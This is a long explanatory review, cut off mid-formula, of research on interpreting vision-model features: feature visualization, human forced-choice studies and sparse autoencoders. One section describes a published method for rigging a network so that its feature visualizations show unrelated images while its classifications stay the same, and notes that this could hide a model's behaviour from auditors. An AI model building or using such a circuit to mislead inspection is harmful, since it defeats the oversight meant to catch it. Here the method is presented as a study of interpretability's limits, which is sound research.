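In his 2020 talk, Olah said that no one understood any non-trivial neural network. He challenged researchers to understand one completely, even if it took immense effort, and suggested InceptionV1 as the obvious target.

Researchers have since come close to fully explaining some very small networks. One is a transformer that does clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that it represents numbers as sines and cosines and adds them using trigonometric identities. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a glossary entry from the AI company ZeroEntropy, describes this circuit as fully reverse-engineered down to the weights. But the researchers could recognise the method because the task has a known, exact mathematical solution, and there is no such formula for recognising a Norfolk terrier.

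No one appears to have met Olah's challenge for a classifier of ordinary photographs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review led by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, describes the obstacles that remain to reverse-engineering networks. Researchers have explained only part of InceptionV1, and its breed features are among the parts they have studied least closely.

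## Do pictures of what activates a unit tell people what it detects?

Pictures help people tell what a unit detects, but real photographs usually help more than synthetic images designed for that purpose. In the main test, people predicted which of two photographs activates a unit of InceptionV1 more. They were right in 82% of trials after seeing synthetic images as examples and in 92% after seeing real photographs. The comparisons were easy because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range.

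### How to make a feature visualization

Let *x* be the image, which for InceptionV1 is a list of about 150,000 pixel values, and let *a*(*x*) be the unit's activation, averaged over its map. The program starts with random noise and computes the gradient ∇*a*(*x*). For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value increased. The program then changes all the values at once:

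new *x* = *x* + *s*∇*a*(*x*)

The number *s* sets the size of the step. If the gradient for one pixel's red value is 0.02 and *s* is 10, the program adds 0.2 to that value. Repeating this step is called gradient ascent. *Feature Visualization* used a refined version with 2,560 steps per image.

Gradient ascent alone produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns that still activate the unit strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The patterns seem to come partly from layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring values, because these layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

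One remedy is a regulariser *R*(*x*), a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. The program then maximises

*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. For example, *R* can measure how much neighbouring pixels differ. This suppresses noise, but it also suppresses real edges.

Another remedy is to transform the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can build up. *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. It also treated the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves and adjusted the waves instead of individual pixels, which reduced the noise further.

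The strongest remedy is to search only among images that a second, generative network can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but it may be unclear which network their content comes from. A visualization of an ear detector might include a whole terrier's face just because the generator never produces an ear without a face.

Ears and noses occur together in photographs, so photographs that activate a unit may not show which of the two it detects. The original argument for feature visualization was that it separates what causes a unit's activation from what merely accompanies the cause. If so, people should understand units better from its synthetic images than from photographs.

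### The forced-choice task

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with units from throughout InceptionV1. Participants did the forced-choice task described earlier, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images that were either all synthetic or all natural. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then saw the correct answer.

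In one trial, the correct photograph showed a frog. The strongly activating synthetic images contained eyes and earthy colours, while the other synthetic images contained eyes and limb-like shapes. A frog has all of these, so the participant had to work out which resemblance mattered. Each participant saw different photographs for this unit, and eight out of ten chose correctly with synthetic images, compared with nine out of ten with natural ones.

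The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 units. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 units.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine high and nine low | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine high and nine low | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one high only | 65% | 73% |

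Without reference images, participants in the first experiment scored close to 50%, so both kinds of image were informative. With natural images, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than laypeople. Units that researchers had picked as easy to interpret were at most slightly easier than random ones, so the attractive examples in publications don't seem to be a major source of bias.

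The test photographs were natural, which might seem to give natural exemplars an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues replied that the aim is to explain how units respond to natural images. That is a sensible standard for a network that classifies photographs.

A bigger limitation is that the two test photographs were very different. Out of 50,000 photographs, the correct one came from the 110 with the highest activation and the other from the 20 with the lowest. The researchers chose these extremes to measure the best performance people could achieve, so the scores are little evidence of how well people can choose between similar photographs, such as two of terriers. Participants could also answer by elimination, as described earlier.

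A correct answer also doesn't mean the participant could name the feature. The researchers wrote that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and that they could not tell how the participants had done it.

### Can people predict the effect of covering part of a photograph?

If synthetic images show what causes a unit to activate, they should help people predict how the unit responds when that cause is missing. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by hiding parts of photographs.

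Researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering about a sixth of the image. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. For a dog-head detector, one square might cover the head and the other some grass. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

Five groups of 50 online participants took the test. The group without reference images scored 60%, and the group with synthetic images scored 67%. The other three groups saw natural exemplars, a mixture of natural and synthetic images, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, and scored 66–67%. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

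Simple rules that used no information about the unit did almost as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch. The synthetic images added only a little to what people could guess from the photograph alone, and no more than natural exemplars did. This is good evidence against the claim that synthetic images are better at showing what causes a unit to activate.

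Participants' performance varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. They did well with one unit that seemed to respond to something yellow and black, but were near chance for most others. They also tended to do better when the two activations differed more. A fixed square is also a crude tool, since it may cover only part of what activates the unit, or a lot of other things too.

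### Making a visualization misleading

A visualization can also misrepresent how a unit responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered InceptionV1 so that its visualizations changed completely while its classifications stayed almost the same.

Suppose that unit *F* detects feathers and unit *D* detects doughnuts. The researchers added a small classifier, *E*, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualization. This is an easy distinction, because the synthetic image looks unlike a photograph at every stage. Two new units then use *E* as a switch:

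*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*)

*C* = max(0, *F* + *kE* − *k*)

Here *k* is a number larger than any activation of *D* or *F*, such as 100. A final unit, *A*, adds *B* and *C*.

A photograph of a feather might give *F* = 8, *D* = 1 and *E* = 1. Then *B* is 0, because 1 − 100 is negative, and *C* is 8 + 100 − 100 = 8. So *A* is 8, the same as the feather detector. During visualization, *E* is 0, so *C* is 0 and *B* equals *D*. Gradient ascent on *A* therefore produces a doughnut, even though doughnuts in photographs don't affect *A*.

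Adding this circuit to every unit in the last layer let the researchers shuffle all the visualizations. With a small change, they could make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa. InceptionV1's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they used a different method to make the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. That method relies on visualizations activating units far more strongly than photographs do.

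A company could in principle use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor, though the researchers didn't know whether this would ever be realistic. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, so they also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They made visualizations for ten output classes, ran them through the network and compared the activations in every layer with those that photographs produce. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

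In the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored about 0, meaning that a visualization of "cat" resembled cat photographs no more than an aeroplane photograph did. The similarity rose only in the last third. So even a normal network seems to use largely different processing for visualizations and photographs before giving them high class scores. The test covered only the output units of one network, so visualizations of units in the middle layers might score higher.

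### What can a visualization guarantee?

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what anyone can infer from a unit's visualizations alone. They treated the unit as a function *f* that assigns each image an activation between 0 and 1. They assumed the visualizations are perfect, so a person knows exactly which images activate the unit most and least, and what those activations are. They then asked whether that person could predict *f*(*x*) for a new image *x*.

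Knowing which images activate a unit least and most isn't enough to predict its activation for other images. In a simplified example, an image has a single pixel whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Two units both have activation 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one, so the same two pixels are correct visualizations of both. The first unit's activation stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.9, then rises steeply. The second unit's activation rises steeply at once, reaches 1 at a brightness of 0.1 and stays there. At a brightness of 0.5, the first unit has activation 0 and the second has 1. The safest prediction from these visualizations alone is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 for both units.

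The proof extends this to neural networks in general. Whatever method a person uses to turn the visualizations into predictions, there is a network function with the same visualizations for which some prediction is wrong by at least half the activation range. From the visualizations alone, nobody can even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the activation only rises as the pixel values rise doesn't help. Of the types of function the researchers considered, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input always allow exact prediction. A weaker guarantee is possible if the activation is known to change slowly enough between images.

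The theorem is compatible with the 82% accuracy on the forced-choice task because it is about the worst case. It shows that units with misleading visualizations can exist, but not that training often produces them. The forced-choice results suggest that people's guesses are right for many real units, but the visualization alone doesn't reveal which ones. Natural exemplars have the same limitation, because very different functions can share the same nine strongest images.

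Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. Olah's team took a similar approach to the curve detectors, using visualizations as only one of several kinds of evidence.

### Do newer methods make better pictures?

*Feature Visualization* recommended combining the method with other tools and never presented it as sufficient by itself. Synthetic images can also show things that a fixed collection of photographs cannot, such as how an image would have to change to activate a second unit as well. The Brendel Group, which took part in the study with covered photographs, wrote in its summary that synthetic images have "an important place" in interpretability.

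Some of the poor results may also be due to the 2017 method. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) write in *VITAL* that current methods often produce unrecognisable images with repetitive patterns. Their alternative, based on matching distributions, is meant to produce more understandable images for modern networks.

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the images the older method produced for a vision transformer had far more fine detail than photographs do. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at their average for ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so MACO can still produce recognisable shapes, but it can't fill the image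 with fine noise.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on 174 people with a version of the covering task. In a pilot, people without reference images had scored 83%, because the square that reduced activation less often covered only background. They therefore put that square on another object or on another part of the same object. With two versions of MACO, the odds of a correct answer were 2.0 and 2.5 times as high as without reference images. The older method had no significant effect.

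So better synthetic images can help people, even with a vision transformer, the hardest of the three networks. But no group saw natural exemplars, so the study doesn't show that MACO is better than photographs. It also provides little evidence about fine-grained distinctions. The 19 classes included the Kerry blue terrier and the giant schnauzer, but both copies in a trial came from the same photograph, so participants had to judge which part of the picture mattered and never had to tell one breed from another.

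*DiG-IN* (2023) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make more realistic visualizations. It can also edit a real photograph to raise or lower one unit's activation. For a unit linked to the class "prairie chicken", these edits added or removed dry grass. Such before-and-after pairs come closer than a single picture to showing what causes a unit to activate, though the generator may still introduce details unrelated to the unit.

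More realistic images do not necessarily explain a feature better. Fel and colleagues point out that an informative visualization may have to look unlike a photograph, for example when a model relies on a misleading cue. The same would apply if a model used an abstraction that people don't have. A method that makes every feature look familiar could hide the features that people find hardest to understand.

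### Why the strongest activations are a poor guide to the rest

Even a perfect picture of what activates a unit most shows little about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on its 100 strongest images and 0.5 on the other 49,900. The strongest images contribute 1,000 to the unit's total activation, and the rest contribute 24,950, or 96% of the total. Small activations can matter because there are many of them and because the network adds them to small activations from other units.

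These numbers are invented, but Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a similar pattern in real networks. The highest activations accounted for only a very small percentage of a unit's causal effect. The images that produced lower activations were often very different from those that produced the highest, and could not be reliably predicted from them. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts instead of giving it one label.

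The range of activations that researchers examine can also change what they conclude about a unit. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) says that units which look uninterpretable at very high activations may be interpretable at lower ones, and vice versa. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), the images that activated an output unit most strongly showed no sign of a known bias in the model, but images from the middle of the range revealed it.

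*Feature Visualization* noted in 2017 that researchers can look at photographs from across a unit's whole range of activation, whereas optimisation usually produces only the extremes. But the usual display of nine top exemplars shows only the photographs that activate the unit most.

This is a particular problem for fine-grained distinctions. The nine images that most strongly activate the ear detector imagined earlier might all be clear portraits of Norfolk terriers. In an ordinary photograph, a terrier's ear may be half hidden or blurred and activate the unit only moderately. A spaniel's ear or the corner of an envelope might activate it just as much, but neither would be among the top nine.

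## Does separating mixed features make them understandable?

Separating mixed features makes them somewhat easier for people to understand. In the most direct test, people correctly predicted the activations of separated features in 82–85% of trials, compared with 76–79% for single units of the same networks. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from studying single units, which can look incoherent when they mix several features, even if each feature is simple. But people still failed on many separated features, and there is little evidence that separation makes the differences between similar breeds easier to see.

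### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units but has to represent three features: folded ears, piano keys and sails. Each feature gets a direction, a pair of numbers for how much it adds to each unit. Let the directions be (1, 0) for ears, (0.6, 0.8) for piano keys and (0, 1) for sails. A photograph with piano keys at strength 2 then produces activations of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Six photographs might look like this:

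| Photograph | Feature and strength | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier, close up | Ear, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Terrier, farther away | Ear, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Piano, close up | Keys, 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Piano, farther away | Keys, 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Yacht, close up | Sail, 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Yacht, farther away | Sail, 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The photographs that activate unit 1 most strongly show, in order, a terrier, a piano, another terrier and another piano. For unit 2, they show a piano, two yachts and another piano. Someone studying unit 1 will look in vain for a property that terriers and pianos share. No single unit represents piano keys, although the layer represents them as precisely as it does ears.

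### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

An SAE tries to recover the three directions from the activations alone. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, describe the standard form, which has two steps. Let *h* be the list of activations in the layer. The encoder computes a list *z* of feature activations:

*z* = σ(*W*(*h* − *b*))

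Here *W* is a table of weights with one row per feature, *b* is a list of constants, and σ is a rule that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original activations as *ĥ*:

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*

Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. In the simplest version, σ replaces negative numbers with zeros, and training adjusts *W*, *D* and *b* to minimise

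‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total feature activation, weighted by *λ*.

The penalty separates the features. The close-up piano has activations (1.2, 1.6). Piano keys at strength 2 reproduce these exactly, but so do an ear at 1.2 and a sail at 1.6. The penalty is smaller for the first description because its total activation is 2, compared with 2.8 for the second. Without the penalty, the three-feature dictionary would have no advantage in training, since the two units already reconstruct everything perfectly.

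The penalty also has a side effect, which is to pull every activation slightly below its true strength. Many newer SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and letting σ keep only the *K* largest results. In the example, set *K* to 1, set *b* to zero and use the three directions as the rows of *W*. For the close-up piano, the encoder computes:

- ear: 1 × 1.2 + 0 × 1.6 = 1.2
- piano keys: 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0
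- sail: 0 × 1.2 + 1 × 1.6 = 1.6

The SAE keeps the 2.0 and sets the other values to zero. The decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 2 and gets back (1.2, 1.6). The SAE also gives the right feature and strength for all six photographs, so anyone who sorts them by the second feature will see only pianos.

The method fails when features that rarely occur together appear in the same image. A photograph of a terrier on a yacht, with an ear at 1.2 and a sail at 1.6, has the same activations as the piano. The SAE would detect piano keys, and no other method could distinguish the two cases using only those two numbers. Real layers have hundreds of units, so features interfere with each other much less.

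The training objective rewards sparse features that reconstruct the activations well, but it doesn't measure whether people can understand them.

### Do people do better with separated features?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran the main human comparison in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024). They recruited 481 people for three online experiments using the forced-choice task with real photographs. Each participant saw either single units or dictionary features and completed 40 trials.

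The researchers started from 80 units in each of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the layer's activations on those photographs into ten features. They then chose the feature that was most often the strongest of the ten. Non-negative matrix factorisation is an older method related to the SAE, in which all directions and activations must be zero or positive.

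In the first experiment, participants could often answer by elimination because the two sets of reference photographs showed different subjects. So for the other two experiments, the researchers picked weakly activating reference photographs from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories.

| Experiment | Single units | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
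| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, related categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, related categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Participants thus made between a fifth and nearly two-fifths fewer mistakes with dictionary features than with units. If participants guessed whenever they saw no pattern, the second row implies that they saw one in about 70% of trials with dictionary features and 52% with units. This estimate is rough, because people can rule out answers without seeing the pattern. The researchers inspected their trials and concluded that the control for subject matter had only partly worked.

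Accuracy with dictionary features also rose towards the later layers of both networks, while accuracy with units showed no statistically reliable trend. This is encouraging for features such as dogs' heads and ears, which InceptionV1 detects in its later layers. The dictionary features influenced the networks' answers at least as much as the matching units did, so the gain didn't come from choosing patterns that were readable but unimportant.

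Whether a study tests single units or dictionary features can change which network seems easier to understand. ResNet-50 and VGG16 scored about the same with single units, but ResNet-50 scored 3.6 percentage points higher with dictionary features. Its features were spread across more units, so testing units one at a time had hidden its advantage.

The study has important gaps. It didn't test SAEs, and it built a small dictionary around each unit instead of one for the whole layer. The two new photographs came from opposite ends of a feature's range, as in the earlier forced-choice studies.

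### Evidence from similarity scores

Other studies measure how similar a feature's activating images are, and assume that people will understand the feature better if those images look alike. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used a program to compare the five images that most strongly activate each unit or direction. They checked the program against people's answers in an earlier forced-choice test. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with those answers was up to 0.71 in early layers and lower in later ones. They therefore limited their main analysis to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

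The researchers looked for better directions by sorting the activations of that layer's 256 units into 256 clusters and using each cluster's centre as a direction. The images for these directions were more alike than those for the units. The program also did better with the directions on a simulated forced-choice task, even when the images came from the middle of the activation range. The middle-range result is useful because most tests use only the extremes. But the simple clustering method also beat an SAE, so the result supports looking beyond single units more than it supports SAEs.

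Pach and colleagues studied SAEs on CLIP, a much larger model. Their score averages the similarity of pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. In CLIP's last layer, the best single unit scored 0.01. When the SAE had as many features as the layer had units, its best feature scored 0.57 or 0.82, depending on the type of SAE. With 64 times as many features, the best score was 1.00, the maximum.

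Those are the best features, and the average feature scored only 0.12 to 0.23. Part of the SAE features' advantage over units probably comes from how the score works. A unit has some activation on almost every image, so its score will be close to the similarity of two random images even if the nine images that activate it most all show koalas. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so it doesn't have this problem. The units' scores were almost identical, which suggests that the score can't be used to distinguish coherent units from incoherent ones.

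To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed people 1,000 pairs of image sets and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. The 71 participants agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was close to chance when the two scores were nearly equal and above 90% when they were far apart. So the score tracks what people see as similar, though the study doesn't report how often people judged an SAE feature's images to be more focused than a unit's. Seeing that 16 images are alike is also easier than working out which property activates the feature.

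Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that different measures of SAE quality can disagree. They trained three types of SAE on three vision models and three sets of photographs, for 27 combinations. All the SAEs reconstructed the activations well, but the score from Pach and colleagues never exceeded 0.11. It also did not correlate with another score based on how well an AI system could describe each feature and predict its activations.

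The researchers also tested 16 people on two SAE features. Most participants correctly identified the features' subjects, branches and water, but found it harder to predict how strongly each part of a new photograph would activate the feature. Two features are too few to generalize from, but the result fits the earlier distinction between naming a feature and predicting its activation.

### What SAEs found in InceptionV1

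Similarity scores don't show whether an SAE has found the features the network uses. InceptionV1 is a good test case because researchers already understand some of its early layers well. Gorton used SAEs to find curve detectors that filled gaps in a family Olah's team had studied for years. These detectors responded to drawn curves as one would predict from their neighbours. This is stronger evidence than a set of similar photographs, because the gaps were already apparent from the known detectors.

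Gorton also used SAEs to split units that had been hard to interpret. One unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it into a feature for each orientation, plus a third feature that still responded to both. The third might have been a real feature or a failure to separate the other two, so Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. The third feature weakened and the two single-orientation features strengthened, which suggests that the third was mostly a failure of separation.

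Another unit responds to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. The SAE separated a general boundary feature from a fur feature. A dog classifier might need this distinction, and someone looking at the unit alone could easily miss it.

Gorton presented these as examples, without a systematic count or a test on other people. All of them come from the first five layers studied, well before the network's dog-head and ear detectors. To save computing time, Gorton limited the SAEs for two of these layers to one branch (a group of the layer's filters). Later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches, so these SAEs must have missed some of them.

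### Does a second SAE find the same features?

An SAE that recovers the features a network really uses should learn the same dictionary each time it is trained, but SAEs often don't. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on vision models four times, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. They matched each feature in one dictionary with its closest partner in another and averaged the similarity of their directions. For one common type of SAE on DINOv2, the score was about 0.5, where identical dictionaries would score 1.

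The researchers interpret this as roughly half of the features surviving and half being new, but the average could be the same if every feature in the dictionary had changed somewhat. In one example, the second most important feature for the class "rabbit" in one run had no good match in another, where the closest direction had a similarity of 0.58. Someone interpreting that feature would therefore have been describing something that depended partly on chance.

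Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, requires each feature's direction *d* to be a weighted average of real activations:

*d* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. In the example with two units, *d* could be the activations of the close-up piano, or a point halfway between the piano and a terrier. It couldn't be (−1, 0.5), because no photograph produces a negative activation. Different training runs produce more similar directions because the rule leaves fewer possibilities. A relaxed version of the rule allows small departures from it and reconstructs activations about as well as ordinary SAEs.

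Researchers need features to be stable to build on each other's descriptions, but stability doesn't make features understandable. A direction halfway between the directions for pianos and terriers could be stable and still be a mixture of the two.

Instability may also matter less than it seems to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a group of features can cover the same space across training runs even when the individual features differ. For example, one dictionary might have separate features for ear length and ear droop, while a second might have one feature for long, drooping ears and one for short, drooping ears. Both could cover the same range of ears, and a person could understand that range even if neither set of features were the correct one.

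### Curved families of features

Ear shape raises another problem because it varies continuously, while an SAE represents features as separate directions. In a 2026 paper cited by Chiaburu and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues argue that researchers should study whole families of related activations, called concept manifolds, instead of single directions.

InceptionV1's curve detectors show why this could matter. As a curve rotates, the activation passes smoothly from one detector to the next and eventually back to the first. The whole circle of orientations is the natural thing to understand, but a dictionary can only divide it into pieces. A larger dictionary may divide it into more pieces, so the number of "curve features" depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

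The same could happen with breeds. If ears range smoothly from upright to folded, an SAE might produce five features for five degrees of folding. Each would look like "folded ear" to most people. To see what separates two breeds, a person would have to compare the five features rather than study them one at a time.

### Are separated features better than chance?

A readable feature is good evidence about a network only if a meaningless procedure would not have produced one equally readable. One way to check is to compare the network's units with random directions. *Network Dissection* (2017) randomly rotated the 256 unit directions in a layer of AlexNet, so that each new direction was a random mixture of the original units. As the rotation increased, fewer visual concepts matched any direction. Units are therefore easier to understand than random mixtures, though they are not the best objects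 to study.

As another check, Klindt and colleagues repeated their analysis on untrained versions of their networks and again found directions that were easier to interpret than single units. An untrained network hasn't learned any features, but it still produces similar activations for similar pictures. Photographs of lawns, for example, will produce similar activations because they are green. A method that groups activations can therefore find a "lawn" feature that reflects the photographs rather than anything the network has learned. Klindt and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap in interpretability in untrained language models.

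This weakens the case for separated features but doesn't overturn it. Colin and colleagues didn't include an untrained network in their comparison, so some of the gain in human accuracy may come from the same effect. But they did check that the features influenced the trained networks' answers, and features that only group similar photographs wouldn't necessarily do that.

### Do SAEs isolate fine-grained distinctions?

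Aircraft are a useful comparison with dog breeds because experts can name the parts that distinguish one aircraft from another. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a convolutional network to sort photographs into 70 families of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A330. The network reached 92.2% accuracy. An SAE then rewrote the 768 activations at each position in the last layer as a combination of features from a dictionary of 8,192.

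Sharma inspected the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each of 100 features and chose eight features for further tests. One mostly responds to the struts between a biplane's wings, another to passenger windows on business jets, and another to flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism. None of them responds to only one part. For example, the fairing feature also responds to other places on the fuselage.

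To test whether these features mattered, Sharma blurred the area where a feature was most active and, in a separate test, set the feature itself to zero throughout the image. The table shows averages over the eight features.

| Change | Drop in score for the correct family | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the area around the feature | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random area of similar size | 1.07 | 4.5% |
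| Set the feature to zero | 0.10 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero | 0.00 | 0% |

The features point to parts of the photograph that matter to the network's answer, but removing any one feature hardly changes that answer. Blurring one of those parts removes everything the network could detect there, including what many other features respond to. The network's evidence for an aircraft family is therefore probably spread over many features, so understanding one of them explains only a little of the decision.

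The most specific features are also the hardest to interpret. All 50 of the top patches for one landing-gear feature come from Boeing 737s. The feature may respond to something distinctive about a 737's landing gear, or it may respond to 737s in general and be most active near the wheels. The patches fit both explanations equally well. A researcher could test them by comparing the feature's response to the landing gear of a 737 with its response to that of a very similar aircraft, or by editing the gear and leaving the rest of the aircraft unchanged.

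Even a clean result would not have tested the finest distinctions, because Sharma trained the network on the photographs' family labels rather than their variant labels. The network therefore didn't have to distinguish one kind of 737 from another. Sharma chose the eight features because they looked interpretable, and nobody else tried to interpret them.

Pach and colleagues trained an SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs labelled by species, and checked how closely related the animals or plants were in the 16 images that activated each feature most strongly. In the most specialised group of features, two of these images typically showed members of the same order. Dogs, cats and bears all belong to one order, so these features were far from separating species, let alone breeds. The SAE had only 1,536 features, and a larger one might contain more specific features.

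In 2026, Klotz and colleagues compared SAE features more directly with concepts that people had annotated in photographs, including a set covering 200 bird species. Chiaburu and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that using such annotations in training can make features easier to interpret. Annotations can confirm that a feature matches a known part, such as a red crown. But a feature that matches no annotation could either mix unrelated concepts or capture a precise distinction that the annotators had no word for.

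Features from fine-grained photographs seem harder to describe. *From Activation to Intervention* gave an AI system a written description of an SAE feature and asked which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. The system chose correctly 59–63% of the time for features from sets of bird and car photographs, compared with 71–74% for features from ImageNet. An AI system may fail where a person would succeed, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

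The study also shows that separate features can look the same. Two of them are active on nearly identical images and in the same places, where a pattern appears. One represents whether the pattern is present, and the other represents how dense it is. The researchers could see the difference only by raising and lowering each feature and turning the altered activations back into pictures.

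## Are the features of more capable vision models harder to understand?

The features of more capable vision models are no easier to understand than those of older ones, and may be slightly harder. In an automated comparison of 835 models, the more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. In a 2026 experiment, people understood the features of four foundation models less well than those of an ordinary classifier of the same size. But greater capability may not be the cause, because the models also differ in their training and in how much their units mix features.

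### Did newer models improve on InceptionV1?

Researchers had good reasons to expect newer models to be easier to understand. A larger model has more units, so it may need less superposition. Models trained on more data also make mistakes more like people's, so they may use more human-like features. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2023 with nine models, from InceptionV1, which has 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. Some comparisons changed only one factor. For example, one ResNet-50 had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs, while another had first learned from 400 million images.

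The researchers picked about 84 units at random from each model, 767 in total, and 30 people judged each unit on the forced-choice task. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses. The main results use only the 76,000 responses that passed all the quality checks, which excluded people who answered too quickly or failed obvious trials.

With natural exemplars, people scored around 80% for every model. No model was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and people scored lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers. Most differences between models were too small to be statistically reliable. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% but showed no relation to how well people understood their units. With synthetic images, people's scores fell somewhat as the models' accuracy rose.

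The researchers chose the number of units to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. Their results are good evidence that larger models and datasets brought no large improvement, but they don't rule out a decline of three or four points.

### What happens with less extreme photographs?

The scores near 80% depend on very easy photographs. In each trial, the correct photograph was one of the 200 that activated the unit most, out of about 1.28 million. For ResNet-50 and its counterpart trained on 400 million images, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others do, but about 12,800 rank above it.

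This small change made people's accuracy drop sharply with natural exemplars and fall almost to chance with synthetic images. With natural exemplars, accuracy kept falling as the researchers moved to the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

The harder test might be unfair if units respond to one thing at very high activations and another at lower ones. The researchers looked for this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest images. This is somewhat reassuring, but what a unit responds to could still change along a smooth curve. As described earlier, Oikarinen and Weng found that images with lower activations often look very different from those at the top.

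A unit that detects one dog breed shows why such a change is likely. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training photographs per class, so 12,800 photographs would fill about ten classes. If the unit responded most strongly to Norfolk terriers, most of the photographs near the 99th percentile would have to show something else.

### Comparing 835 models without people

Testing every unit of InceptionV1 with human participants would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced them with a program that judges how similar two images look. The program does the forced-choice task by comparing both new photographs with the reference images.

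Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a photograph *q* and a set of reference images *E*. Let *H* and *L* be the sets with high and low activations, *a* the correct photograph and *b* the other one. The program computes

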